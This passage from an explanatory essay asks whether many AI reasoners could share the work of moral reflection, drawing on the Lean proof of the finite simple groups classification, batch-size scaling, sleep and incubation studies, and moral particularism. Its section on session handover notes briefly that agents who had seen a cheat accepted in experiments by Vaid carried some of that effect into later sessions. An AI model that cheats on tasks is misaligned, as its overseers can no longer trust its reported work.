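Mathematics offers a good test, because mathematicians have proved one famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, without any of them understanding the whole proof. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Combining any two gives another in the collection, and each can be undone. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians.

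Nobody has read the whole proof, according to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*. At best, perhaps a dozen people had a fairly detailed overview. Daniel Gorenstein, who proposed a 16-step plan for the proof in 1971, admitted that neither he nor the referee could follow one of the papers. He announced in print that the proof was finished in 1981, but one large gap remained until 2004. John Thompson, another leading contributor, reportedly said that if the list had missed a group, he would have no chance of finding it.

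The list was nevertheless right. In October 2026, Axiom released a complete proof in Lean, which dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days under human direction. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many small ones. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they had to replace a flawed argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A hundred people with partial understanding had reached a true conclusion despite these mistakes, even though none of them could have checked the whole proof.

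The Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't help anyone understand why. It has 43.1 million lines, so a person reading one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need six years to read it.

Mathematicians can use the theorem without understanding its proof because its statement defines exactly what it covers. Moral principles are rarely so exact. Someone who applies "do not cause needless suffering" to a new case has to decide what counts as needless, which requires knowing why the principle holds. The classification is therefore good evidence that many minds can establish a deep result, but weaker evidence that people could use a moral result established in the same way.

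### The shape of a large proof

The classification also has a dependency graph, which moral philosophy lacks. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build Lean proofs of several major parts of the classification, then mapped which theorems and definitions relied on which others. The graph for one important result, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, contains 30,298 theorems and definitions, including the theorem itself but excluding those already in Lean's standard mathematical library.

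Half of these have at most two layers of other results beneath them, but the final theorem has 458. The longest chain therefore has 459 members, and W/D is about 66. Each depth from 342 to 360 has exactly one theorem or definition. Since each must rely on something exactly one layer down, these 19 form a single chain. If each step had to wait for the previous one, extra workers would have nothing to do along this chain.

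In a test on some of the proofs, running agents in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. More speed might be possible, because Lean lets people assume a theorem and prove it later. With the statements already in the literature, different workers can prove steps 342 and 343 at the same time. The original mathematicians had to discover what to prove. The graph describes only the finished argument, so it can't show how long a chain of thought that discovery required.

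### Results from the Polymath projects

In the Polymath projects, mathematicians solve problems together in public, mostly in blog comments. Timothy Gowers started the first in 2009 to find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. He and Michael Nielsen reported that in 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, totaling 170,000 words. Any of them could read all of that in about 12 hours, so dividing the work didn't prevent one person from understanding the whole proof.

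In 2013, after years of working alone, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A group project then lowered this figure to 4,680, and later to 246 using a method that James Maynard had found outside the project. Individuals seem to have supplied the new ideas, and a group rapidly improved on them. But this is only one case, and the members who made the improvements had to understand Zhang's argument first.

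### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell say the mathematical community did know the proof of the classification, with different members knowing different parts. In the same way, NASA can know how to build a space shuttle if one employee can make the fuel, another can design the software, and so on. Some members of the group also need to know how the parts fit together.

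Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. *Group Understanding* begins with the simple view that a group understands something if most of its members do. It describes two historians, one who blames the fall of Rome on invasions and one who blames it on corruption. Each cause would have been enough on its own, so both are partly right, but each rejects the other's explanation. Both historians understand something about why Rome fell, but together they can't give a consistent account.

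The opposite view is that a group can understand something even if its members don't. For example, the crew of the USS Palau brought their ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction, although no one aboard could have done it alone. But it's hard to say who does the grasping. *Group Understanding* proposes that a group's grasp consists in the way its members depend on each other. *A conceptual defense for when groups should be regarded as epistemic agents* (2020) looks instead at what we gain by treating the group as a single agent. If this reveals patterns in the group's behaviour that we can't easily trace to individual members, the group may count as an agent with understanding of its own.

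Part of this dispute is about what to call understanding, but we can test a group of AI reasoners for the six abilities without settling that. One could give the group unfamiliar moral cases and see whether it reaches the right conclusions for the right reasons. A group that did this reliably would have most of what people want from understanding. But it would be slower than one mind whenever a case involved two members' specialties, because they would have to exchange messages to see a connection that one person might notice at once. Its understanding would also be fragile, as mathematicians found with the proof of the classification. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Stephen Smith, one of the experts on it, told an interviewer, and as these experts grew old they worried that mathematics would lose the proof.

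### Steps and examples in learning

If understanding has to build up in one mind, it matters how much extra resources can speed up that mind's learning. Researchers have studied this closely in neural networks. A network learns by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers. Before each adjustment, it processes a batch of examples, each of which gives a direction for the change. Many processors can work on the same batch at once, but each adjustment has to start from the numbers that the previous one produced.

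In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the number of steps, S, and the total number of examples, E, needed to reach a given level of performance roughly follow the relation

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1.

Smin is the number of steps needed with unlimited examples at every step, and Emin is the number of examples needed with unlimited steps. The relation follows from averaging. One example gives a noisy estimate of the best direction, and averaging a batch of B examples gives a better one. With a very large batch, the estimate is almost perfect, so more examples hardly help. If each step makes 1/(1 + C/B) of the progress it would make with a perfect direction, for some constant C, then S = Smin(1 + C/B). Since E is S times B, E = Emin(1 + B/C), where Emin is C times Smin. The two brackets in the relation are then C/B and B/C, whose product is 1.

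C is called the critical batch size. At this size, the network needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. If Smin is 1,000 and Emin is a million, C is 1,000.

| Examples per step | Steps | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million |

Going from 100 to 1,000 examples per step saves 9,000 steps and requires 900,000 extra examples. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 saves only 90 steps and requires 90 million extra examples. The number of steps can also be written as Smin + Emin/B, which has almost the same form as Brent's bound. But surplus examples add to the work, unlike surplus workers in Brent's setting, who can sit idle.

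The critical batch size varies widely. McCandlish and colleagues noted that useful batches ranged from tens of thousands for recognising images to millions for playing the video game Dota 2. In 2024, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size for language models grows mainly with the amount of training data rather than the size of the model. William Merrill and colleagues reported in 2025 that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off during training. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, they trained a language model in 43 percent fewer steps than the original run, with slightly better results.

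If moral learning worked like this, a few reasoners would be enough at the start, when almost any example would show which way to go. More would help later, when the remaining improvements were subtle. Beyond some number, adding more would save hardly any time.

This is only an analogy, and the numbers don't apply to moral reflection. The training runs had a fixed measure of success, whereas moral reflection may change what counts as success. Smin also depends on the training method, so a better method can lower it. And the relation describes small adjustments in an average direction. If half of a group thinks a theory is too demanding and half thinks it isn't demanding enough, their average advice is to leave it alone, even if the theory needs a new concept.

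### Learning once and copying the result

Each human expert has to learn separately. If mastering moral philosophy takes ten years, training a thousand experts takes 10,000 years of study. An AI system could do the ten years' worth of learning once, and its developers could then copy it a thousand times. The serial depth is still ten years at human speed, but the total work of learning falls a thousandfold.

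Copying also avoids the difficulty people have in passing on understanding by explaining it. A copy starts with everything the original learned, including skills that nobody can put into words. This removes much of the objection that workers on short shifts could never master a deep subject. One system could study population ethics for a simulated decade, and a million copies with that background could then each spend an hour on a different question. Developers could also keep copies from earlier stages and go back to one if later learning went wrong.

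The original still has to learn one step at a time before it can be copied, and any mistake it picks up goes into every copy. The copies also stop sharing what they learn once they start working on different things. During training, processors can combine the updates from their examples at every step, but this brings back the trade-off between steps and examples. Copying also spreads understanding only among AI systems, so people would still have to learn at their own pace.

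### What a model carries into its next session

All this assumes that AI systems can keep learning over long periods. Current language models get most of their knowledge from their original training, and they normally don't change while people use them. What they learn during a task stays in the *context*, the text that the model can take into account at one time. A developer can copy a context exactly, so a copy of the system can continue from the middle of a thought. But context is limited, and when it fills up, the system usually replaces the older parts with a summary.

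The longest single run reported by Nie and colleagues lasted 9.17 days and used 3.5 billion tokens. The agent's context was compressed 606 times, or about once every 22 minutes. In effect, the agent handed over to itself almost as often as the players in Ought's programming relay handed over to strangers, and the project still succeeded. The agents had advantages that those players lacked, including saved records of the state of the work and a growing library of proofs checked by Lean. Passing on the context from earlier work on the same section of a book also cut the time taken by 26.5 percent and the number of tokens by 18 percent.

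Further training can build new knowledge into the model itself, so that it no longer takes up context. But Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, says models still learn very inefficiently from small, specialised collections of text. His remedy is to have AI expand a small collection into a large, varied one and train on that. This might help a model absorb its own notes from a long reflection, though training couldn't recover anything important that the notes left out.

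Written records tend to leave out some of what experts know. In the classification of finite simple groups, some theorems were so familiar to the experts that nobody had written them down. Gorenstein and others began a new version of the proof, partly to correct errors and explain how the parts fit together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that publishing unwritten theorems can preserve them, but can't preserve the experts' know-how and understanding in the same way.

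A handover note from one AI session to the next probably has similar gaps. It might record that an objection failed, but not the related objections the model considered and dropped, or how close the decision was. Vaid's experiments on cheating give a rough idea of how much can be lost. When a new agent took over with only notes, the effect of having seen an accepted cheat fell to less than a fifth of its size. It was fortunate that a bad habit faded, but good judgment built up over a long discussion could fade in the same way.

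Lean makes these losses less serious in mathematics, because the next session can rely on a theorem Lean has checked without knowing why it is true. A session that inherits a moral principle needs the reasons too, or it won't know when to make an exception. Researchers could measure the loss by giving one agent the full record of a long moral discussion and another only the notes, then asking both about cases the discussion never covered.

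## Incubation, sleep and elapsed time

An AI agent tends to lose something whenever it stops and hands over its notes, but people sometimes come back from a break with the answer. The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of this in 1908. He had been working hard on what he called Fuchsian functions when he left for a geological excursion, which put the mathematics out of his mind. As he stepped onto a bus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, and he checked the result when he got home.

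Poincaré believed that his mind had kept working on the problem unconsciously. He considered the simpler explanation, that rest had refreshed him, but thought it less likely. He also insisted that unconscious work achieves nothing unless conscious work sets it going beforehand and checks the result afterwards. In *The Art of Thought* (1926), the social psychologist Graham Wallas turned this into four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. *Incubation* here means progress on a problem after a period of not consciously working on it.

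Brent's bound includes only steps of work, not idle time. If moral insight also needs idle time, a model that reasons for a simulated century without pausing might miss ideas that a philosopher would get by sleeping on the problem.

### Whether breaks help

People remember the breaks when they had an idea and forget the others, so anecdotes can't show that breaks help. In a typical experiment, all participants work for the same amount of time, but half take a break in the middle. According to *The Past and Future of Research on So-Called Incubation Effects* (2024), researchers didn't reliably observe a benefit until the late twentieth century, when they began to study *fixation*, in which someone gets stuck on a wrong approach.

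*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the existing experiments and found that taking a break from a problem helped overall. Breaks helped more with tasks that require many ideas, such as listing uses for a brick, than with word or visual puzzles. They also helped more after longer preparation, as Poincaré would have expected. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) put the average benefit at 0.39 standard deviations, based on 195 results from 52 studies. This means an average person who took a break would do better than about 65 percent of people who didn't. The true benefit may be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

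### Sleep and a hidden rule

In 2004, Ullrich Wagner and colleagues tested whether sleep helps people notice a shortcut. Participants saw strings of eight digits, each a 1, a 4 or a 9. They compared the first two digits and wrote the same digit if the two matched, or the third possible digit if they didn't. They compared this result with the next digit in the string, and so on, until they reached the seventh result, which was the answer. For the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the results are 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 9. Nobody told the participants that the last three results always mirror the three before them, so the second result is always the same as the answer.

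After some practice, participants spent eight hours asleep, awake at night or awake during the day. When they returned to the task, 13 of the 22 who had slept (59 percent) found the shortcut, compared with 5 of 22 (23 percent) in each of the other groups. Being well rested doesn't explain the difference, because only 25 percent of people who first saw the task after a night's sleep found the shortcut. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, including Wagner, 2013) also gives the usual success rate as about 20 percent.

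Two later studies used a 20-minute break instead of a whole night. Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, gave 103 people the same number task. During the break, participants sat in a dark room holding a bottle, which would fall and wake them as they drifted off. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, followed much the same procedure but used a different task, and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants learned which of two keys to press depending on how a cloud of dots moved. After a while, the colour of the dots also gave the answer, but nobody told the participants.

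N1 is the lightest stage of sleep, and N2 is the next. The table shows how many participants found the hidden rule after the break, grouped by the deepest stage they reached.

| Task | Stayed awake | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number strings (2021) | 31% (15 of 49) | 83% (20 of 24) | 14% (2 of 14) |
| Moving dots (2025) | 56% (10 of 18) | 64% (14 of 22) | 86% (24 of 28) |

Deeper sleep looks harmful in the first study and helpful in the second. The different tasks or the small group of 14 people could explain the conflict. Neither team could assign people to a sleep stage, so those who slept more deeply may have differed in other ways.

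Löwe and colleagues also report that 71 percent of all participants found the rule, compared with 49.5 percent in an earlier study without a break. But among the 40 who stayed awake or reached only N1, the figure was 60 percent, too close to 49.5 to show that rest or light sleep helped. In Lacaux and colleagues' study, the insight came an average of 94 trials after the break ended. If the break helped, it seems to have made people readier to notice the rule later, rather than leading them to find it during the break.

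### Sleep and harder problems

Results with other problems are mixed. *After Being Challenged by a Video Game Problem, Sleep Increases the Chance* (Beijamini, Pereira and colleagues, 2014) found that people who napped were almost twice as likely to solve a problem in a video game, but it tested only 29 people. *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* found that a full night's sleep helped with the same game.

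On the other hand, in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) asked 77 people to solve classic puzzles and work out how a magician had done ten tricks. Three hours of sleep between attempts made no difference. *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving* (Brodt, Pöhlchen and colleagues, 2018) found that a break helped but sleep added no further benefit. *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping* reports no benefit from daytime naps for problems that lack a clear statement or solution. Such problems are more like moral questions than strings of digits are.

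Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, point out that in the successful studies the solution was often present in what people had seen before they slept. Something similar could happen in ethics when a person notices a principle behind many of their own judgments. It seems less likely when the question needs a concept that nobody has yet.

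Their own experiment used the riddle "Zoe throws a stone and it lands in the sky. How?" (She is playing hopscotch, and in France the last part of the course is called the sky.) Participants who hadn't solved it either napped for up to 90 minutes or did a jigsaw puzzle. Before and after, they rated how closely 190 pairs of words related to the riddle belonged together. Those who reached REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, came to see distant ideas as more closely connected than those who stayed awake did. But only 5 of 44 then solved the riddle, compared with 4 of the 20 who stayed awake. With so few solvers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It still shows that sleep can change how someone connects the ideas in a problem without leading them to a solution.

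*Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to steer dreams. The researchers recruited 20 people, mostly frequent lucid dreamers, who often realise that they are dreaming. Each unsolved puzzle had its own soundtrack, and the researchers played half of the soundtracks during REM sleep. Participants dreamed more about the puzzles whose soundtracks were played. *Sound cues may turn sleep into a problem-solving tool* (Brookshire, 2026) reports a rise in solving from 17 to 42 percent. However, the sounds improved solving only among participants whose dreams the sounds had influenced, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data. Mackenzie points out in *Scientists infiltrated volunteers' dreams to boost their creative thinking* that earlier stages of sleep might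 also have produced the ideas.

### Unconscious thought theory

In 2004, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, so people should make complex choices after a distraction instead of thinking them through. In the standard experiment, participants read 12 facts about each of four cars, then spend three minutes either thinking about the cars or doing a word-search puzzle before picking the best one. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62 percent of the distracted participants chose correctly, compared with 31 percent of those who deliberated.

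Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the experiment with 399 students under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after a distraction. They chose correctly 58.2 percent of the time after deliberating and 61.9 percent after the distraction, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. The researchers suggest that people make up their minds while still reading the facts, so what they do next has little effect on their choice.

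They also combined 61 results from published experiments, including their own. Distraction had a small average benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, which fell to 0.02 after they corrected for missing unfavourable results. A separate analysis of doctors' decisions, *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), found no significant benefit. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) shows that citations of the theory nevertheless kept rising after the number of new studies began to fall.

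The theory's failure removes what would have been the best reason to think that a distracted mind does a kind of thinking that deliberate reasoning can't. It doesn't refute incubation in general, because the participants were choosing between options they had just read about, not returning to a problem they had got stuck on.

### Whether time itself does the work

Playing sounds during sleep can help separate the effect of elapsed time from the effect of what the brain does in that time. In *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (2019), 57 people learned to associate unsolved puzzles with sounds, and researchers played half of the sounds overnight. The next day, participants did better on the puzzles whose sounds had been played. Elapsed time can't explain the difference, because each person spent equally long away from both sets of puzzles. The evidence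 isn't firm, though, because similar sounds didn't help in the video-game study.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why breaks help, one of which is forgetting. Suppose someone has to find a word that goes with "dust", "cereal" and "fish". They may think of "box", which goes with "cereal", and get stuck on it. After a break, "box" comes to mind less readily, and they may find "bowl". In this explanation, time matters only because people can't forget on purpose. A fresh copy of an AI model with no record of the earlier attempt starts without the fixation. If each fresh attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of starting down the wrong path, ten attempts would all do so only about once in 1,000 cases.

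A fresh copy loses useful preparation along with the failed approaches, whereas a person who forgets "box" still remembers the puzzle. Developers could reduce this loss by passing on only the facts established so far. Starting afresh also can't remove a fixation that comes from the model's training. When four fifths of the metaphors from a group of models compare time to a river, another copy will probably do so too.

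Another possible process is *spreading activation*. Thinking of one idea makes related ideas easier to bring to mind, and this activation might keep spreading after the person stops concentrating, until it reaches a useful idea. Thagard and Verbeurgt's coherence networks work somewhat like this. A computer can run hundreds of their rounds in a moment, but it has to run them in order.

A break also gives people more chances to come across a clue. In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two strings from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one string and swing it. Maier would brush against a string as if by accident, and many people then solved the problem without realising he had given them a hint. Parallel reasoners could replace much of this waiting. If a thousand copies each read a different book for an hour with the unsolved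 problem in mind, they would come across about as many possible clues as one copy reading for a thousand hours. But books may not contain the clues a person would get from experience, such as caring for a dying parent.

Sleep may help because the brain replays recent memories and reorganises them. Some theories hold that non-REM sleep must stabilise memories before REM sleep can form new connections between them. Bieth and colleagues suggest that a 90-minute nap may have been too short for this. People can't speed the process up, but nothing suggests that it must take a night in every kind of mind. Löwe and colleagues compare the weakening of connections during sleep to *regularisation*, a machine learning technique that shrinks a network's internal numbers towards zero. In their earlier simulations of artificial networks, regularisation combined with noise made sudden insights more likely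 without any sleep.

The simplest explanation for incubation, which Poincaré rejected, is that tired people think badly and rest restores them. Lacaux and colleagues mention a study in which ten minutes of quiet rest more than doubled the number of people who found the hidden rule in the number task, compared with ten minutes of activity. But Sio and Ormerod found that with word puzzles, an undemanding task during the break helped more than rest did, which recovery from tiredness doesn't explain. Software doesn't get tired, but mistakes in a model's record can make later mistakes more likely, so clearing that record may be the closest equivalent to rest.

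None of these explanations gives elapsed time a role of its own. Each describes a process that takes people time but that a machine might run faster, divide among copies or skip. Psychologists could still have missed something, and nobody seems to have tested whether AI systems benefit from an equivalent of incubation on moral questions.

### AI processing between queries

AI systems can use the time between questions, but only by computing. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematics problems into a background passage and a question. Normally, a model receives both at once and does all its reasoning while the user waits. In their method, the model first receives only the background, works out facts that might be useful and rewrites the passage to include them. When the question arrives, the model answers it using the rewritten passage.

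On two sets of problems, working through the background before the question arrived cut the reasoning needed afterward to about a fifth for the same accuracy. More advance work raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on one set and 18 percent on the other. When ten questions about the same background shared this preparation, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computing costs ten times as much while a user waits.

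The gains were larger when the question was easier to predict from the background. On the easier set, the ordinary method did slightly better when the model could reason at length after seeing the question, perhaps because the notes contained distractions. Writing five sets of notes in parallel generally worked better than writing ten.

Despite its name, this method is closer to Wallas's preparation than to incubation, because the model reasons explicitly throughout. It shortens the wait after a question is asked, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the chain of steps from the background to the answer. In a long reflection, AI could use the method while people were reading or voting. For instance, it might work out what several accounts of welfare imply for digital minds before anyone asks about filling the galaxies with them. The method would help much less when the next question depends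 on an objection nobody has thought of.

### Delay and moral judgment

Sleep loss seems to make moral decisions harder. In 2007, William Killgore and colleagues kept 26 adults awake for 53 hours and found that they took longer to respond to dilemmas about directly harming someone. *Sleep and dreaming are for important matters* describes an experiment in which 32 hours without sleep lowered people's scores for flexible and original thinking. These findings are a good reason not to decide humanity's future while sleep-deprived, but they don't show that a rested person gains moral insight from further sleep.

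Delay can also let strong feelings pass. Michael Luca and colleagues estimated in 2017 that laws requiring people to wait before they receive a handgun reduce gun homicides by about 17 percent. Presumably some buyers calm down and drop a plan they would have regretted. They probably already knew that murder is wrong, so the delay helped them act on a moral belief rather than find a better one.

It can be harder to tell whether the cooler judgment is better. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel reported in 2011 that people accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers when they answered at once, but 60 to 80 percent after a delay of about ten minutes. Someone who sees rejection as mere spite will consider this an improvement, but someone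 who thinks people should stand up to unfair treatment, even at a cost to themselves, may think the delay weakened a sound judgment.

Very few experiments test whether incubation improves moral thinking. Nieuwenstein and colleagues found 129 published comparisons between deliberation and distraction, only seven of which concerned moral judgment. Three used moral dilemmas, and in the other four, participants judged whether a company had treated job applicants fairly. The fairness task resembles the choice between cars, because the researchers decide how many fair and unfair features the description includes. The dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a changed verdict might be better or worse.

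A more useful experiment could adapt the number task. Participants would judge many moral cases whose verdicts follow from one unstated principle, then sleep, rest or keep working before judging more. Researchers could record when each person discovered the principle, and give the same cases to AI models with and without a fresh start. This would measure how people notice moral patterns, but not whether the principle is true.

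### Evidence that arrives only with time

Even if no mind needs time for ideas to incubate, moral reflection may have to wait for evidence that only later events can provide. On many kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, children used to sleep in communal houses apart from their parents, partly because the founders believed in equality and shared responsibility. By the end of the 1990s, nearly all kibbutzim had given this up. Some of the parents who objected had grown up in the communal houses. A philosopher in 1920 could have raised the same objections, but couldn't have known how those children would look back on their upbringing.

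Trying a principle in many places at once gives better evidence, because people can compare the results and rule out local causes. It doesn't give the evidence sooner, since a child takes about 20 years to grow up however many communities take part. Reformers who could think of three designs at the start could test them together in about 20 years, but they would need about 60 if they had to see how the children raised under each design turned out before choosing the next.

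Faster thinking can do little to shorten such delays. Suppose a reflection requires 100 years of sequential thinking and five ten-year trials, each of which depends on what people learned from the one before. At human speed, it takes 150 years. If AI does the thinking 1,000 times as fast, the reflection still takes a little over 50 years, which is only about three times as fast.

AI could reduce the need for new trials by studying old ones. Thousands of communities in history lived by unusual principles, and many copies of an AI could search their letters and court records far more thoroughly than historians have. Simulations could also help, but they can mislead if their designers are wrong about how people respond to a new way of life, which is often what the trial is supposed to find out. Early signs, such as how content children are at age five, would shorten a trial only if they reliably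 predicted what those children would think as adults, and checking that would require waiting for at least one group of children to grow up.

Waiting also can't settle every moral question. A trial might show what it is like to live a barely happy life and whether those who live one are glad to exist, but not whether a universe with more such lives is better than one with fewer.

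## Which moral questions split and which do not

Whether a universe with more barely happy lives is better than one with fewer is a single question, but answering it takes several kinds of work. Someone has to find out which principles contradict each other, look for cases that count against each principle, and eventually decide what to believe. A thousand reasoners could easily share some of this work, while other parts seem to need one mind that keeps the whole problem in view. Four tests help to tell which is which:

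1. Can people answer the parts without each other's results?
2. Is the interface small, so that a short message contains everything the others need to know about a part?
3. Do the answers combine by a known rule, such as adding them up?
4. Can someone check each answer?

Counting the votes in a national election passes all four tests. Polling stations count at the same time, each sends in one number per candidate, officials add up the numbers, and anyone who doubts a result can ask for a recount. Writing a novel with fifty authors would do badly on all four. Nobody can write chapter 12 without knowing what happened in chapter 11, and a chapter that reads well on its own may still make the book worse.

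The worst of these problems is having no rule for combining the answers, because the question would stay open even if every part were answered correctly.

### When good things are bad together

The simplest rule is to add up the moral considerations, like weights on a scale. Suppose a mayor's neighbour, a builder, offers her an expensive birthday present, and his firm has also made the best bid for a town contract. Accepting the present would be friendly, and awarding his firm the contract would be good for the town, but doing both would look like bribery. With made-up scores, her four options might compare like this.

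| | Doesn't award the contract | Awards the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the present | 0 | 2 |
| Accepts the present | 1 | −6 |

A worker who studied only presents would report a score of 1, and a worker who studied only contracts would report 2. Adding these gives 3 for doing both, but the right score is −6, even though neither worker made a mistake. If a third worker studied the pair and reported a correction of −9, the three numbers would add up to the right score.

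However, there can be a great many corrections. Twenty yes-or-no factors form 190 pairs, which a team could easily study one by one, but they also form 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 combinations in all. A million AI copies could judge nearly all of these combinations as wholes, one each, but every further factor doubles the number, and 40 factors would produce more than a trillion. How well a moral question splits therefore depends partly on how many factors interact at once.

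Philosophers have long warned against calculating the value of a whole by simply adding up the values of its parts. In 1903, G. E. Moore used the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from that sum. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives everyday examples. Mediocre footballers who cooperate well can beat a team of brilliant players who don't, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

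Ignoring such interactions can undermine a common kind of moral argument. In 1975, James Rachels compared two men who each want an innocent cousin dead. One man drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that this also holds for euthanasia. Shelly Kagan objected in 1988 that arguments like this rest on the "additive fallacy". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, such arguments assume that a factor that matters must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. This would be true if moral factors added up. But perhaps the difference between killing and letting die matters only when the person's motives are decent. Comparing two men with murderous motives would then miss it.

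A divided team could easily commit this fallacy, because the obvious job for someone who studies only one factor is to compare two cases that differ only in that factor.

Brown thinks the dispute about addition matters less than it seems, because we can often choose parts whose values do add up. For the mayor, give these values to four statements about what she does:

- She does at least one of the two things: −1.
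- She doesn't only accept the present: −2.
- She doesn't only award the contract: −3.
- She doesn't do both: 5.

If she does both, the first three statements are true, and their values add up to −6. The values of the true statements also add up to the right total for each of her other options. So addition alone doesn't limit how we can judge the mayor's options. But this doesn't help divide the work, because we have to judge all four options as wholes before we can find the four values.

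### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Moore and Kagan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he holds that any consideration that counts for an act in one case could count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, a remark's humour is usually a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, and during a minute's silence it may be a reason to keep quiet, because people might laugh. If Dancy is right, a worker who studied humour separately couldn't even say whether it was good or bad.

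Dancy uses this claim to support *particularism*, the view that morality doesn't depend on principles. Defenders of principles have several replies. Brad Hooker and Roger Crisp, among others, say that the full reason includes more than Dancy thinks. Perhaps being funny, harmless and welcome to its hearers always counts in favour of a remark. Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen point out that whether a reason counts for or against an act could vary in a regular way, which principles could describe. Kant, for instance, seems to have thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the act is otherwise permissible. McKeever and Ridge add that people who judge new cases well must be responding to some such pattern, though critics think that people can have this skill without a complete set of principles.

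Selim Berker objects to particularism on different grounds. He argues that particularists have to deny that any finite rule leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict, and that without such a rule it is hard to see what they mean by saying that a reason "counts in favour" of something.

These replies make it plausible that there are rules for combining moral considerations. But people can divide the work only if they know those rules, and a rule with ten thousand exceptions that nobody has written down wouldn't help them combine their results. Garrett Cullity's middle view, from *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, may be more useful. He thinks some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. If he is right, workers could safely study the stable considerations separately, provided they could identify them.

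Even if Dancy is entirely right, a thousand copies of a reasoner could still work in parallel, each judging a thousand different cases as wholes without relying on principles. But they couldn't split one case into its factors, judge those separately and add up the results.

### Proving that principles conflict

The table gives rough answers to the four tests for some tasks that a long reflection would probably include.

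| Task | Parts independent? | Small interface? | Known rule? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that principles conflict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing which principle to give up | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing animals' capacity for welfare | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Finding counterexamples to a principle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Weighing liberty against welfare | No | No | No | No |

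Population ethics is full of proofs that attractive principles conflict. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) summarises one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that any complete ranking of populations must have at least one of six unwelcome implications. They include:

- The Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.
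- The Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add people with bad lives than to add a larger number of people with lives worth living.
- Anti-Dominance: one population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off.

*Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a simpler proof that shows how such results work and needs only two conditions. The first, Quantity, is that enough extra people can always make up for a small drop in everyone's welfare. The second, egalitarian dominance, is roughly that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other.

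The argument starts with any number of people at welfare level 100 and assumes that a life at level 3 is barely worth living. Quantity implies that some larger population at level 99 is at least as good, that some still larger population at level 98 is at least as good as that, and so on, reaching level 3 after 97 steps. Egalitarian dominance then strengthens "at least as good" to "better", which gives the Repugnant Conclusion.

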